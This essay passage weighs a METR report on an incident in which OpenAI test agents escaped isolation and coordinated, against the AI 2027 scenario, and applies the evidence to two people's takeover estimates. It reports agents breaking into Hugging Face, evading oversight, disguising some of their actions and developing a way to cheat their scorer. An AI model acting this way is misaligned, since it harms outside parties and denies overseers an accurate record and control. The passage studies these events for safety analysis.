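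*AI 2027* shows only that somebody could write such a story, while METR's report describes what agents really did. The report still has limits, since its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The incident also drew attention because it was so dramatic. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the message board.

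The incident is most relevant to unintended goals. Both Ruth and Karl can accept that the agents pursued a passing score in ways their developers had not wanted. The agents also resembled Agent-4 from *AI 2027* in one respect. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't care about being shut down, but the group protects its interests. In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But their goal was to pass a test, and the incident does not show that they had any lasting aim to gain power.

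The incident also bears on oversight, because the agents' isolation failed and they kept communicating for days. According to FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. OpenAI says that the test lacked the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. We therefore can't tell from the incident whether those safeguards would have worked. But it is a reason not to rely on the claim that control is easy, because a leading AI company failed to keep agents apart, even if doing so requires no scientific breakthrough.

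Investigators could also read much of the agents' reasoning in ordinary English, whereas Agent-4 thinks in long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their story would be more optimistic if the AI systems doing most AI research still reasoned openly in English. But in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, so overseers can't simply trust the record.

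The incident is much weaker evidence about AI research, because it doesn't show how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The agents were organized enough to divide up complicated work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But they were badly mistaken about their situation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as METR's report that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat. They didn't use it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

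Whether AI could win remains untested. The agents broke into a company, but no government had given them weapons or factories, and their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended.

People have already told the incident as different stories. FAI's title uses the sociological term "normal accident" for a failure caused by ordinary faults in a complex system. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and objects to an account of rising and falling "agent civilizations" whose members were "giddy with excitement". These descriptions suggest different remedies, but they are compatible. Poor isolation gave the agents an opportunity, and something in their training probably made them inclined to take it. Accounts of the incident all have to fit the same messages, unlike the rival endings of *AI 2027*.

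Ruth had given a 60% chance, and Karl 20%, that some powerful AI would have dangerous goals its developers failed to correct. Suppose both now think an incident like this was 60% likely if that claim is true and 40% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so Ruth's figure rises to 69% and Karl's to 27%. If they leave their other figures alone, including the 4% and 0.4% they had set aside for other routes to a takeover, Ruth's four steps multiply to about 31%, raising her total from 30% to about 35%. Karl's multiply to about 0.8%, raising his total from 1% to 1.2%. The incident is evidence for both of them, but they remain far apart, largely because they still disagree about whether an AI could get enough power and use it before people stopped it.
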